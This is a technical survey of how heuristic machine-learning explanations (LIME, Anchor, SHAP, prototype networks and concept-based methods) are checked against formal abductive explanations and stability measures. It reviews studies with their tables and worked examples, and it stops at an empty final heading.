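*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) reports the first systematic check of LIME and Anchor against proofs. The models it uses are boosted trees, in which many small decision trees each add a number to the score of a class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. Each path through a tree becomes one logical condition in a formula. To validate an explanation, a solver searches once for a counterexample.

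They illustrate the check with a very small model that sorts zoo animals into seven classes. It has one tree per class, and each tree uses one feature. For example, the amphibian score depends on whether the animal has a tail, and the reptile score on whether it is venomous. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor explained this prediction with the snake's values for hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the same dataset has the same four values, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

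The error is easy to trace from the model's weights. The model does not use two of Anchor's four features, hair and teeth. Among the seven features it does use, the toad differs from the pit viper only in having no tail and no venom, and Anchor's explanation includes neither. The missing tail raises the amphibian score from −0.055 to 0.008, and the missing venom lowers the reptile score from 0.029 to −0.045.

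For the main experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues trained models with 50 trees per class on five datasets and explained the prediction for every distinct row. The models predicted whether a person earns over $50,000 (adult), whether a loan turns out bad (lending), whether someone reoffends (recidivism and compas), and whether a person is a good credit risk (german). The table gives the share of explanations that were optimistic, the share that were sufficient but contained unnecessary features ("reducible"), and the share that were sufficient and minimal.

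| Dataset | Inputs | Anchor: optimistic | Anchor: reducible | Anchor: minimal | LIME: optimistic | LIME: reducible | LIME: minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% |
| lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| compas | 778 | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% |
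| german | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% |

Over all 15,467 inputs, about 64% of Anchor's explanations and 61% of LIME's were optimistic. LIME had an advantage because Ignatiev and colleagues gave it the number of features in a proven explanation, while Anchor had to set the length of its explanations itself.

The lending model seems to have been easy to explain. Proven explanations for it contain 1.4 features on average, so a method that finds the one dominant feature is usually right. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments on the lending data, a very low credit score alone was enough to predict a bad loan. At the other extreme, proven explanations for the german model contain nine of its 21 features on average, while Anchor's contained about two.

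### Repairing an explanation

When the solver finds a counterexample, Ignatiev and colleagues repair the explanation with a variant of the deletion procedure. It starts from the whole input and tries to delete the features that the original explanation did not name before trying those it did. This order tends to preserve the original features but does not guarantee the smallest possible change, which would be much harder to compute. If the original explanation is already sufficient, the procedure starts from that explanation and removes whatever features it can, which they call refining.

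For the pit viper, the repair dropped hair and teeth, kept milk and fins, and added feathers, backbone, legs and tail. With these six values fixed, reptile scores at least −0.045, even for an animal without venom, and every other class scores below −0.05.

Repair made most explanations longer. The table gives the average number of features before and after repair. The last column shows the results for a slower version of the method that finds a smallest explanation.

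| Dataset (features) | Anchor | After repair or refinement | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult (12) | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| lending (9) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| recidivism (15) | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| compas (11) | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| german (21) | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

Anchor's explanations on these datasets were therefore short in large part because they left out features that the prediction depended on. On four of the datasets, validating an explanation took under 0.2 seconds per input on average, and repairing one took under half a second. For the german model, repairing an explanation took about eight seconds and finding a smallest one took about a minute. Ignatiev and colleagues expected the method to suit small and medium-sized models.

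### How many matching inputs are exceptions

In the audit, even one counterexample, however rare, made an explanation optimistic. Also in 2019, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues tested the precision that Anchor reports with each rule in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. They used binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all −1 or 1, because these networks can be translated into formulas with only yes-or-no variables. A model counter then estimates how many inputs match the rule and how many of those get the same prediction. Dividing the second number by the first gives the rule's precision when every matching input has equal weight.

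For 300 random inputs from each of three datasets, the precision Anchor reported for its anchors averaged more than 0.99. The precision found by counting was lower by an average of 0.34 for adult, 0.25 for recidivism and 0.13 for lending. Roughly a third of the adult inputs matching a typical anchor therefore got a different prediction.

They then repeated the count using only inputs near the original, which differed from it in at most half of the features outside the rule. The gaps shrank to 0.20 for adult, 0.21 for recidivism and 0.08 for lending. The counter's formal guarantee allows each count to be off by a factor of 1.8, but Narodytska and colleagues cite tests in which the actual error was about 4%.

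These gaps could come from sampling error in Anchor's estimates or from a difference in distributions, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Anchor samples from rows of real data, while the counter weights all combinations equally, however unusual. A rule can therefore hold for 99% of resampled rows but only 65% of all combinations. The experiment does show that a reported precision of 0.99 is hard to interpret without knowing the distribution used to measure it.

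### The case for Anchor

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin never promised that an Anchor rule would always hold. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which describes an earlier version of the method, says that changes to the rest of the input do not matter "with high probability". The 2018 paper repeats that such changes do not matter, but adds that the prediction is "(almost) always the same". A rule can pass a 95% threshold and still have counterexamples, as {a} did for the neuron.

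On real data, the anchors performed about as promised. Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors for boosted trees on held-out rows. Rows that matched an anchor got the predicted class 96.2% of the time for adult, 94.8% for recidivism and 99.3% for lending. Ignatiev and colleagues used smaller boosted-tree models on the same datasets and found counterexamples to 80.5%, 99.4% and 3.0% of anchors, respectively. These results are compatible because an anchor can be right about nearly every row in a dataset and still fail for some combination of values outside it.

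Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether anchors help people. They asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict what a model would do on new inputs, and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. After one explanation for the adult model, students with an anchor were right in 100% of the cases they answered, against 68.3% with a LIME explanation and 54.8% with no explanation. In two tasks where the model answered questions about a picture, 93.0% and 98.9% of the students' answers were correct with anchors, against 57.5% and 76.3% with LIME. Students also needed less time with anchors, and 21 of the 26 preferred them.

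But the benefit was uneven. After one explanation of the recidivism model, both groups were right about 98% of the time, and after two explanations of the adult model, students with LIME were slightly more accurate, at 89.9% against 87.4%. Students with anchors also answered less often, 43% of the time after one explanation of the adult model, against 89% with LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues see this as a strength, because the students could tell when a rule did not apply. The questions for the adult and recidivism models used random test rows, so the study supports anchors as a guide to ordinary cases, but it did not test whether an anchor implies the prediction.

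Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in their 2018 paper. An anchor can become very long near the boundary between classes. For one man, to whom the model gave a 57% chance of a high salary, the anchor needed nine of the 12 features. Two anchors with different predictions can also match the same input. They consider such conflicts unlikely and suggest raising the threshold if one occurs.

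### Ruling out impossible inputs

If a solver can use any combination of values, it can refute an explanation with an impossible case, such as an unmarried husband. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, measured how far such cases account for the poor results. They extracted if-then rules from the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, then the status is married", and kept only those with no exceptions in that data. The solver could then use only counterexamples that obeyed all the rules.

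The experiment covered three kinds of model and 62 data tables derived from 24 datasets. For LIME and SHAP, Yu and colleagues kept every feature whose score supported the prediction. The table gives the average share of explanations that were sufficient, first over all inputs and then over inputs that obey the rules.

| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
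| LIME | 6.1% → 31.1% | 38.3% → 60.6% | 8.2% → 47.9% |
| SHAP | 49.5% → 91.7% | 72.9% → 93.8% | 58.9% → 95.0% |
| Anchor | 24.0% → 73.9% | 13.9% → 73.0% | 6.6% → 70.1% |

The defence is therefore largely right about Anchor. Excluding impossible inputs removed about two thirds of Anchor's failures on each kind of model, but more than a quarter of its explanations still had a counterexample that broke none of the rules. LIME improved less, and on decision lists most of its explanations still failed.

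SHAP's high figures are partly due to the sign rule, which can keep a large part of the input. When Yu and colleagues minimised the explanations that passed, most of them shrank considerably for all three methods. The rules also shortened the proven explanations. For boosted trees on the adult dataset, the smallest abductive explanation fell from an average of 5.0 features to 2.8, which helps explain why short anchors passed more often.

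The reliability of the higher figures depends on the rules. On held-out test data, each rule was right about 99% of the time on average. But Yu and colleagues used nearly 2,000 rules per dataset, and together these may exclude some inputs that do occur. A rule may have no exceptions in the training data only because nobody happened to record them. The figures with rules may therefore be somewhat too favourable, while those without rules are too harsh. Yu and colleagues provide a procedure that lists the rules on which a particular explanation relies, so that users can judge for themselves.

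Yu and colleagues also compared running times. For binarized networks, a proven explanation took about 0.2 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for Anchor, 16 for LIME and 183 for SHAP. For boosted trees, SHAP was fastest at 6 milliseconds, while a proven explanation took 80. Sampling was therefore not generally faster on models of this size.

Marques-Silva accepts that the 2019 audit treated all inputs as possible and that the later results are less negative. He still advises against model-agnostic methods and Shapley values wherever trust matters, especially where a failure could be catastrophic. The remaining counterexamples support his advice for anyone who needs a guarantee, but they are a weaker objection if the aim is to learn how a model usually behaves, which is what the user study tested.

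### Audits of 2025 and 2026

The figures from 2019 and 2022 describe small models. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) compared proven explanations of neural networks' predictions with those of Anchor and SIS (Sufficient Input Subsets), which also relies on sampling. Both methods ran faster than the proofs, but at most 25% of their explanations were sufficient. The problem found in boosted trees thus also appears in neural networks.

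Other comparisons measure agreement with proven explanations, which is a weaker test. In 2020, *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* listed all the abductive explanations of each prediction and counted how often each feature appeared in them. Anchor's features and SHAP's top five usually overlapped with the features that appeared most often, but for more than 2,000 inputs Anchor's explanation contained none of those features. This makes those explanations suspect, though a feature that rarely appears can still belong to a sufficient set.

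Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar (2025), in *Extending XReason*, compared feature rankings for a boosted-tree model that detects network attacks from 18 features. They ranked the features in a proven abductive explanation first and all others second, then measured how closely this ranking correlated with those from SHAP and LIME. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME. However, a full ranking of 18 features cannot correlate perfectly with one that has only two levels, and a different abductive explanation of the same prediction would have given a different result. Jemaa and colleagues also explained the same inputs twice. SHAP gave identical scores and rankings every time, while LIME's changed every time.

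Some recent work no longer checks whether explanations are correct. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* compares Anchor with proven explanations only by running time and length, on the grounds that the proven explanations are correct by construction. It treats a model's refusal to answer as a third class so that Anchor can handle it.

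## Exact checks of explanations given as prototypes or concepts

LIME, SHAP and Anchor explain a model from outside, so their explanations can easily differ from what the model computes. Researchers have also built networks that explain each prediction by showing comparisons used to compute it. A well-known design for images is the prototype network, which compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. The comparisons shown may still not imply the prediction, because the network makes many more than it shows.

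### How a prototype network classifies an image

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the prototype network ProtoPNet and trained it to recognise 200 species of birds. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. A standard image network converts the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, one for each region. This grid is the latent representation.
2. ProtoPNet measures the distance d between each vector in the grid and each prototype, which is a vector of the same kind taken from a training image. It converts the distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. The closer the two vectors, the higher the score.
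3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest score found anywhere in the grid. This is the prototype's activation.
4. It computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the activations and predicts the class with the highest score.

Each species has ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000. Training pulls some part of each image towards a prototype of the image's class and pushes all parts away from the prototypes of other classes. It also replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a training image of the same class, so that users can see it as part of a real photograph. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker matched a prototypical head with a score of 6.499, and its wing matched a prototypical wing with a score of 4.392.

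Chen and colleagues called ProtoPNet interpretable because its explanations "are actually used during classification". *This Looks Better than That* (2024) defends the design on similar grounds, arguing that a user can audit each part of the reasoning as a visible comparison followed by a product and a sum. On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same network without prototypes, and with some base networks it was higher.

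This defence is correct for the full calculation, since the activations of all the prototypes determine the class scores exactly. But few people would read 2,000 comparisons, so an explanation usually shows only the most active prototypes.

### The penguin example

In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) use a small example to show what can go wrong. Their network has five prototypes and distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. The names in the table are only for the reader, since the network does not learn any.

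| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation in the original | Activation in the counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For the original image, the emperor score is 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the royal score is 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network predicts a royal penguin. An explanation that shows only the most active prototype would show the royal's beak, with an activation of 8, which implies that no other activation is above 8.

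The counterexample fits this explanation. The royal's beak is still the most active prototype, at 8, and the royal score is still 115. But the two emperor prototypes are much more active, which raises the emperor score to 137 and changes the prediction. The same explanation can therefore accompany a prediction of either class, which makes it optimistic in the sense of the 2019 audit of LIME and Anchor.

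### Repairing the explanation inside the network

Soria and colleagues repair such explanations by adding similarity scores until the prediction is guaranteed. They call the result an abductive latent explanation. It gives some of the scores exactly, and these limit the values the other scores can take.

To check a candidate explanation, the method compares the predicted class with each rival in turn. It sets every activation that favours the rival to the top of its allowed range and every activation that favours the predicted class to the bottom. Because the class scores are weighted sums, this is the worst allowed case for the predicted class against that rival. If the predicted class still scores higher than every rival, the explanation is sufficient. The check takes only simple arithmetic, whereas proofs about individual pixels need a solver or verifier.

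The simplest bounds come from the order of the activations. If an explanation gives the k highest activations, all the others must lie between 0 and the lowest of those k. For the penguin, if we know only that the royal's beak has an activation of 8, the others can range from 0 to 8. In the worst case, the emperor scores 216 and the royal 120, so the explanation does not guarantee the prediction. Adding the next highest activation, the emperor's neck patch at 3, limits the remaining three activations to at most 3. In the worst case, the emperor now scores 81 and the royal 95, so the prediction is guaranteed. The explanation now includes a prototype of the other species, because its low activation shows how weak the evidence for an emperor is.

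Two other methods use the positions of the prototypes, which are fixed after training. Their explanations consist of pairs of one grid vector and one prototype, with the exact similarity for each pair. The first uses the triangle inequality. If a vector is at distance 1 from prototype A, and A is at distance 5 from prototype B, the vector must be between 4 and 6 from B, so the method can bound the vector's similarity to B without computing it.

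The second method uses intersecting spheres to bound a vector's distance to a prototype. A vector at distance 3 from one prototype and 4 from another lies on a sphere around each. If the prototypes are 5 apart, a single sphere of radius 2.4 encloses all the points where the two surfaces meet. The vector's distance to any third prototype is therefore within 2.4 of the distance from this sphere's centre to that prototype. Each further known distance gives another sphere to intersect with the last enclosing sphere, and the sphere that encloses their intersection is never larger than the smaller of the two.

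With either method, the algorithm adds pairs until the check succeeds, then tries to delete them one at a time, as in the deletion procedure for features. The resulting explanation is minimal for the bounds used, but tighter bounds might allow a shorter one.

### How long the repaired explanations are

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven image datasets, with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average number of items in a sufficient explanation, separately for correct and wrong predictions. An item is one activation for the ordering method and one pair for the triangle method.

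| Dataset | Prototypes | Ordering: correct | Ordering: wrong | Triangle: correct | Triangle: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 8.8 | – | 6.2 | – |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 | 276.7 | 394.3 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 | 394.8 | 973.5 |
| Oxford Pet | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 | 748.9 | 18,130 |
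| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992.1 | 31,633.6 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 | 670.9 | 98,000 |

The MNIST sample contained no wrong predictions. The triangle figures come from only five images per class, except on CIFAR-10. The sphere method exceeded a two-day limit on the last four datasets and gave longer explanations than the triangle method on the first three. Soria and colleagues had to widen some bounds because of rounding errors in software that computes distances, and the wider bounds may have made explanations longer.

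The ordering method needed more than ten activations on average on every dataset except MNIST. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the original explanations, which show ten prototypes, were optimistic. The evidence is strongest for birds. Their earlier workshop paper, *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations* (2025), tested another bird model, with an accuracy of 68%, and found that the top ten prototypes were never enough and that explanations needed 427 on average. The evidence is weaker for cars, where correct predictions needed only 12.3 on average, so ten may have been enough for many of them.

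Wrong predictions had longer explanations than correct ones on all six datasets where wrong predictions occurred. For birds and pets, the triangle method kept every possible pair for a wrong prediction. Such an explanation is sufficient only because it leaves nothing out, as with the whole input, so it doesn't show which comparisons mattered. Soria and colleagues suggest using explanation length as a sign of the model's uncertainty.

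### Is the network or the demand for proof at fault?

Soria and colleagues accept that people cannot interpret explanations with thousands of items, but they blame the networks for the explanations' length. In the workshop paper, they suggest that a ProtoPNet can have a "disorganized" latent space, in which prototypes of different classes are poorly separated.

Suppose each class has ten prototypes, which count equally towards that class and not at all towards others, and the ten most active prototypes all belong to the predicted class. No other prototype can be more active than the least active of these ten, so no other class's prototypes can add up to more. These ten would therefore be enough to imply the prediction. When an explanation needs hundreds of prototypes, either the image strongly activates prototypes of other classes or the weights are very uneven.

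But the proof may be stricter than an image classifier needs, because it covers every combination of activations within the bounds, whether or not any image can produce it. The penguin counterexample requires a bird that strongly resembles both species, and nobody has shown that the encoder could produce those activations from a real photograph. Impossible combinations also accounted for most of Anchor's failures in the audits of tabular models.

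The CIFAR-10 results suggest that this matters for prototypes too. The grid there has only one vector, so an activation is the same as a pair and the two methods can be compared directly. Taking the prototypes' positions into account shortened the average explanation of a correct prediction from 36.9 items to 6.6, so most of the original length came from geometrically impossible combinations. On CIFAR-100, the same change still left 277 items. For birds, neither method produced an explanation short enough to read, but tighter bounds might shorten those as well.

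The large counts are therefore good evidence that ten prototypes do not prove the prediction. They are weaker evidence that real images with the same ten activations often get different predictions, because the check does not search for such images. A short list, together with the weights, can still show which comparisons contributed most.

Even a proven explanation does not establish that a prototype means what it appears to mean. The workshop paper acknowledges that its guarantee assumes a "proper encoding" of the image. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested this assumption on ProtoViT, a more recent prototype network. They replaced the prototypes of a bird classifier with the closest matches from photographs of cars, and the network still classified birds with 85% accuracy. Images that the network treats as similar may therefore look quite different to a person.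 A sufficient explanation in terms of these prototypes would be valid as a statement about similarity scores but would not help someone recognise a bird.

Baniecki and Biecek also tampered with a network that classifies skin lesions, so that a hidden trigger in the image changed its prediction from benign to malignant. In one version of the attack, the explanation stayed the same when the prediction changed. The same visible explanation can therefore accompany different predictions on actual images, although the attack required modifying the model.

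The image regions shown to users are also imprecise. According to *This actually looks like that* (2024), each vector in ProtoPNet's grid depends on a large area of the image, so its similarity maps are coarse. Pixels outside the highlighted rectangle can affect the score, so the score may change even when the rectangle stays the same.

### Explanations made of named concepts

Prototypes have no names, so users have to guess what each one represents. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, instead use named concepts such as "harbour" and "forest". Their method works on an existing vision model and does not require a specially built network. It splits the model into an encoder, which turns the image into a vector called an embedding, and a head, which predicts a class from the embedding.

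The method finds concepts in an embedding using CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space. Captions that mention a concept give a direction in this space, and a linear map connects the space to the vision model's own embeddings. Erasing a concept removes the embedding's component in that direction while changing the rest as little as possible. A set of concepts is sufficient if the head predicts the same class no matter which of the other concepts are erased. A concept-based abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set. For one photograph of a ship, {harbour} was such an explanation.

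The guarantee covers only altered versions of a single image's embedding. It does not cover other photographs that contain a harbour, or the addition of a concept that the original image lacks, so it does not imply that the model labels every picture of a harbour as a ship.

Even this limited domain is too large to check completely. With the 150 to 300 concepts that Canizales and colleagues used, there are at least 2^150 combinations to erase when no concept is held fixed. They therefore assume that the head is monotonic, meaning that if the model still predicts the original class after some concepts are erased, restoring one of them never changes the prediction. Under this assumption, they can check an explanation with a single test by erasing every concept outside it and seeing whether the predicted class stays the same.

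Canizales and colleagues tested the assumption by starting from explanations that had passed and restoring up to ten random concepts, one at a time. The prediction stayed the same in 99% of tests on satellite images of lakes that one model mistook for pasture, but in only 53% of tests on images of rivers that another mistook for crops. Most of the other results were between 65% and 88%. They concede that strict sufficiency is not guaranteed and describe the support for it as probabilistic. Some of their abductive explanations may therefore not be sufficient for the prediction, even within their own domain. Their contrastive explanations are better supported, because the paper proves that the simplified definition gives the same minimal sets without the assumption.

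In practice, the method tests fixed-baseline sufficiency, with erasure as the baseline. It tests one altered embedding, whereas the prototype check covers every activation within its bounds. This helps explain why one or two concepts can be enough when a ProtoPNet may need hundreds of activations. The result also depends on how the concepts are erased. One of the three erasure methods often changed the VGG19 models' predictions before any concept had been removed, so Canizales and colleagues did not use it for those models.

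The same short explanations often passed the test for many images. In each of the four groups studied most closely, such as correctly classified cats, five or fewer explanations covered every image with at least one erasure method. This makes them useful summaries of how a model usually behaves, but an explanation still has to be tested on each image.

Some of the most widely shared explanations were strange, such as {fairy} and {coal} for satellite images of crops. One explanation for ships combined boat, sausage, wreck and sea. Canizales and colleagues use irrelevant concepts to detect spurious reasoning in a model. They also note that the linear maps to CLIP may account for why some models' explanations are more plausible than others', in which case an odd concept could come from an error in the map.

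## Experiments that change the input slightly and compare explanations

These experiments compare the explanations of two inputs, whereas an exact check for counterexamples examines the explanation of one. Researchers change an input so little that the prediction stays the same, explain both versions, and measure how much the explanations differ. Most of these experiments test methods that score every feature, so the usual measures compare lists of scores and work less well for sufficient sets.

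### How researchers measure the change

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, set up the comparison as a search for the worst case. For an input x with explanation I(x), they look for the change δ that

> makes D(I(x), I(x + δ)) as large as possible, while no feature changes by more than ε and the prediction stays the same.

D measures how much two explanations differ. Other researchers add random noise, which shows the effect of ordinary measurement error, or compare x with its neighbours in a dataset. Three measures of difference are common:

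- Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that are still in the top k after the change.
- Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of all the features. It is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses.
- The local Lipschitz ratio is the distance between the two explanations divided by the distance between the two inputs. Researchers report the largest value they find near x.

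One way to explain the output of the neuron with score 2a + b + c − 2 is to multiply each feature by its weight. At (0.9, 0.8, 0.3), this gives the features scores of 1.8, 0.8 and 0.3. If a falls to 0.84, its score falls to 1.68 and the others stay the same. The order is unchanged, so the overlap is complete and the rank correlation is 1. The ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input is 0.12 / 0.06 = 2.

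Rankings change easily when several features have nearly equal scores, so *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) measures how clearly the scores are separated. On images, top-k overlap also treats a high score that moves to the neighbouring pixel as completely lost. The Lipschitz ratio may have no upper limit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists a finite limit among the properties proposed for scoring methods and notes that plain gradients lack it in practice.

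*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses "stability" in another sense. The input stays fixed, and an explanation is stable if the prediction stays the same when a few more features are added to those shown.

### The experiments of 2017 and 2018

Ghorbani and colleagues tested three ways of scoring an image's pixels. The simple gradient is the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. Integrated gradients adds up such derivatives along a path from a reference image to the input. DeepLIFT passes the score back through the network layer by layer, relative to a reference.

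The experiments used 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly. Randomly moving every pixel value up or down by 8, on a scale from 0 to 255, reduced the average overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after the change to below 30% for all three methods. Deliberate searches, which took up to 300 small steps towards a different explanation, had a much larger effect. In one case, the search moved the region marked as important from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, while the network still recognised the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

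The figure for random changes makes the maps seem less stable than they look. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues report that random changes did not substantially alter the maps' overall shape, although small patches of importance appeared and disappeared. Of the measures they tried, the shift in a map's centre of mass agreed best with the change a person sees, and changes found by deliberate search shifted the centre much further than random changes did.

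The problem also affected influence functions, which explain a prediction by ranking the training examples that contributed to it. For a network that distinguishes roses from sunflowers, only two of the five most influential training images, on average, stayed in the top five after a deliberate change of size 8 to the input image.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, introduced the local Lipschitz ratio to measure how much explanations change relative to changes in the input. They applied it to LIME, SHAP and five methods that need access to the network's internals, searching for the largest ratio within 0.1 of each input. On tabular data they explained random forests with LIME and SHAP, and on handwritten digits they compared all seven methods. Every method was sensitive to small changes in the digits, LIME most of all. They also found an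 image almost identical to a photograph of a bull mastiff. The network gave both images the same class, with probabilities of 0.7308 for the photograph and 0.7307 for the other image, but their gradient maps were very different.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that LIME and SHAP are less stable than gradient-based methods. The search probably understated the gap, since it allowed LIME and SHAP only 40 evaluations per input, against 200 for the other methods, because they were slower to run. But Jemaa and colleagues found that LIME's scores vary even between two runs on the same input. Dividing that noise by a tiny distance gives a large ratio whether or not the change in the input had any effect. The formula also does not require the prediction to stay the same, although the prediction barely changed in the examples that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe.

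### Curvature and turning gradients

Suppose a model's score is the larger of two features, p and q. At (0.51, 0.50) the score is 0.51, and its gradient is (1, 0) because only p affects the score there. At (0.50, 0.51) the score is still 0.51, but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each feature by 0.01 has moved all the importance from p to q without changing the output. The gradient jumps where p equals q because the graph of the score has a crease there.

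Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, turn this picture into a bound. The Hessian is the matrix of a function's second derivatives, and it describes how quickly the gradient changes. The difference between the gradients at two points is the sum of all the changes along a path between them. So if the size of the Hessian never exceeds H*, then

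> ‖∇g(x) − ∇g(x′)‖ ≤ H* × L,

where g is the score of the predicted class and L is the length of the path from x to x′. A network with low curvature must therefore have stable gradients. The reverse does not follow, because a network can bend sharply in some places and be almost flat around the input in question.

The output of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces joined at creases, like the score made from p and q. Its gradient is constant within each piece but changes abruptly between pieces, so Dombrowski and colleagues prove a separate version of the bound for these networks. They later trained networks to bend less, as the bounds also suggest doing.

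Ghorbani and colleagues add that images are vulnerable because they have so many pixels. In their simplest model, the output is a nonlinear function of one weighted sum of the pixels. Tiny shifts in every pixel, each in the worst direction, add up to a large shift in the sum, which grows with the number of pixels. Consistent with this, they found explanations harder to change for the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset than for ImageNet photographs. The simple model explains only part of the effect, because changing the input multiplies all its gradient scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. A network needs several nonlinear units before the ranking of pixels can change.

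Stability depends on more than the network's curvature. Dombrowski and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the range of pixel values to the CIFAR-10 test images, and used five methods to explain one network's predictions. The table gives the average correlation between the explanations before and after adding the noise.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Correlation |
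|---|---|---|
| Gradient | derivative of the class score | 0.32 |
| Gradient × input | derivative times the pixel's value | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | derivatives summed along a path from a reference image | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | derivative, with negative parts blocked on the way back | 0.78 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | share of the score passed back through each layer | 0.91 |

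The network, images and noise level were the same for every method, so the spread from 0.32 to 0.91 comes from the methods. The methods at the bottom of the table don't necessarily explain the network better. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, point to earlier tests by Adebayo and colleagues, in which guided backpropagation behaved like an edge detector regardless of what the network had learned. A little noise leaves most edges in a picture intact, so such a method would be stable even if it revealed nothing about the network.

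### When a sufficient set switches

Curvature cannot explain changes in sufficient sets. The three-input neuron's score has no curvature, since its gradient is (2, 1, 1) everywhere. Yet lowering a from 0.9 to 0.84 changed the result of a deletion run that tests b first from {a, c} to {a, b}. The result changed because a crossed a threshold. When a is 0.85 or lower, a and c no longer guarantee class 1.

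The table shows what happens as a falls further, with b at 0.8 and c at 0.3. The neuron predicts class 1 throughout.

| Value of a | All abductive explanations | Run that tests b first | Run that tests c first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.85 | {a, b} and {a, c} | {a, c} | {a, b} |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.85 | {a, b} | {a, b} | {a, b} |
| Above 0.45, up to 0.6 | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} |

The switch at 0.85 was avoidable, since {a, b} is an abductive explanation on both sides of that value. Below 0.6, {a, b} no longer guarantees the class, so any method that returns abductive explanations has to add c. In general, the procedure could have kept the same explanation for both inputs if some set is an abductive explanation of both. If no such set exists, the change was unavoidable given the model.

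The score made from p and q shows the opposite pattern. Suppose the model predicts class 1 when the larger of the two is above 0.4. At both (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51), p alone is sufficient and so is q alone. A deletion run with a fixed order therefore returns the same set at both points, even though the gradient shifts entirely from p to q. So stable gradients do not guarantee stable sufficient sets, or vice versa.

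The Lipschitz ratio is of little use for sets. If we write {a, c} as (1, 0, 1) and {a, b} as (1, 1, 0), the distance between them is about 1.4, and dividing by the change of 0.06 in a gives a ratio of about 24. The ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach the threshold at 0.85 from opposite sides. The share of features that the sets have in common is more informative. Here it is one in three, because of the three features in either set, only a is in both.

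Few studies have measured how often abductive explanations change between neighbouring inputs. *Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples* illustrates the risk with a medical example, in which an explanation that holds for a blood pressure of 140.0 may fail at 140.1. Its experiments give only indirect evidence about similar inputs, because they do not count such failures. They used small neural networks, each with two hidden layers of ten neurons, and groups of similar inputs with the same predicted class.

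For every input in a group, the experimenters computed all the abductive explanations and scored each feature by how many of them contained it, giving more weight to short explanations. They averaged the scores over the group and measured the correlation between the group's ranking of features and each member's. The correlation would be 1 if all the members had the same explanations. The average over ten groups was 0.91 for a dataset on Parkinson's disease, 0.85 for wine, 0.82 for leaves, 0.73 for diabetes and 0.56 for types of glass.

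The order of deletion cannot have caused these differences, because the scores cover every explanation. The glass network in particular seems to rely on different features for similar inputs. But each group consisted of separate records, which can differ by much more than a measurement error, so the figures do not measure how often a reading of 140.1 would change the explanation.

### Is an unstable explanation a fault?

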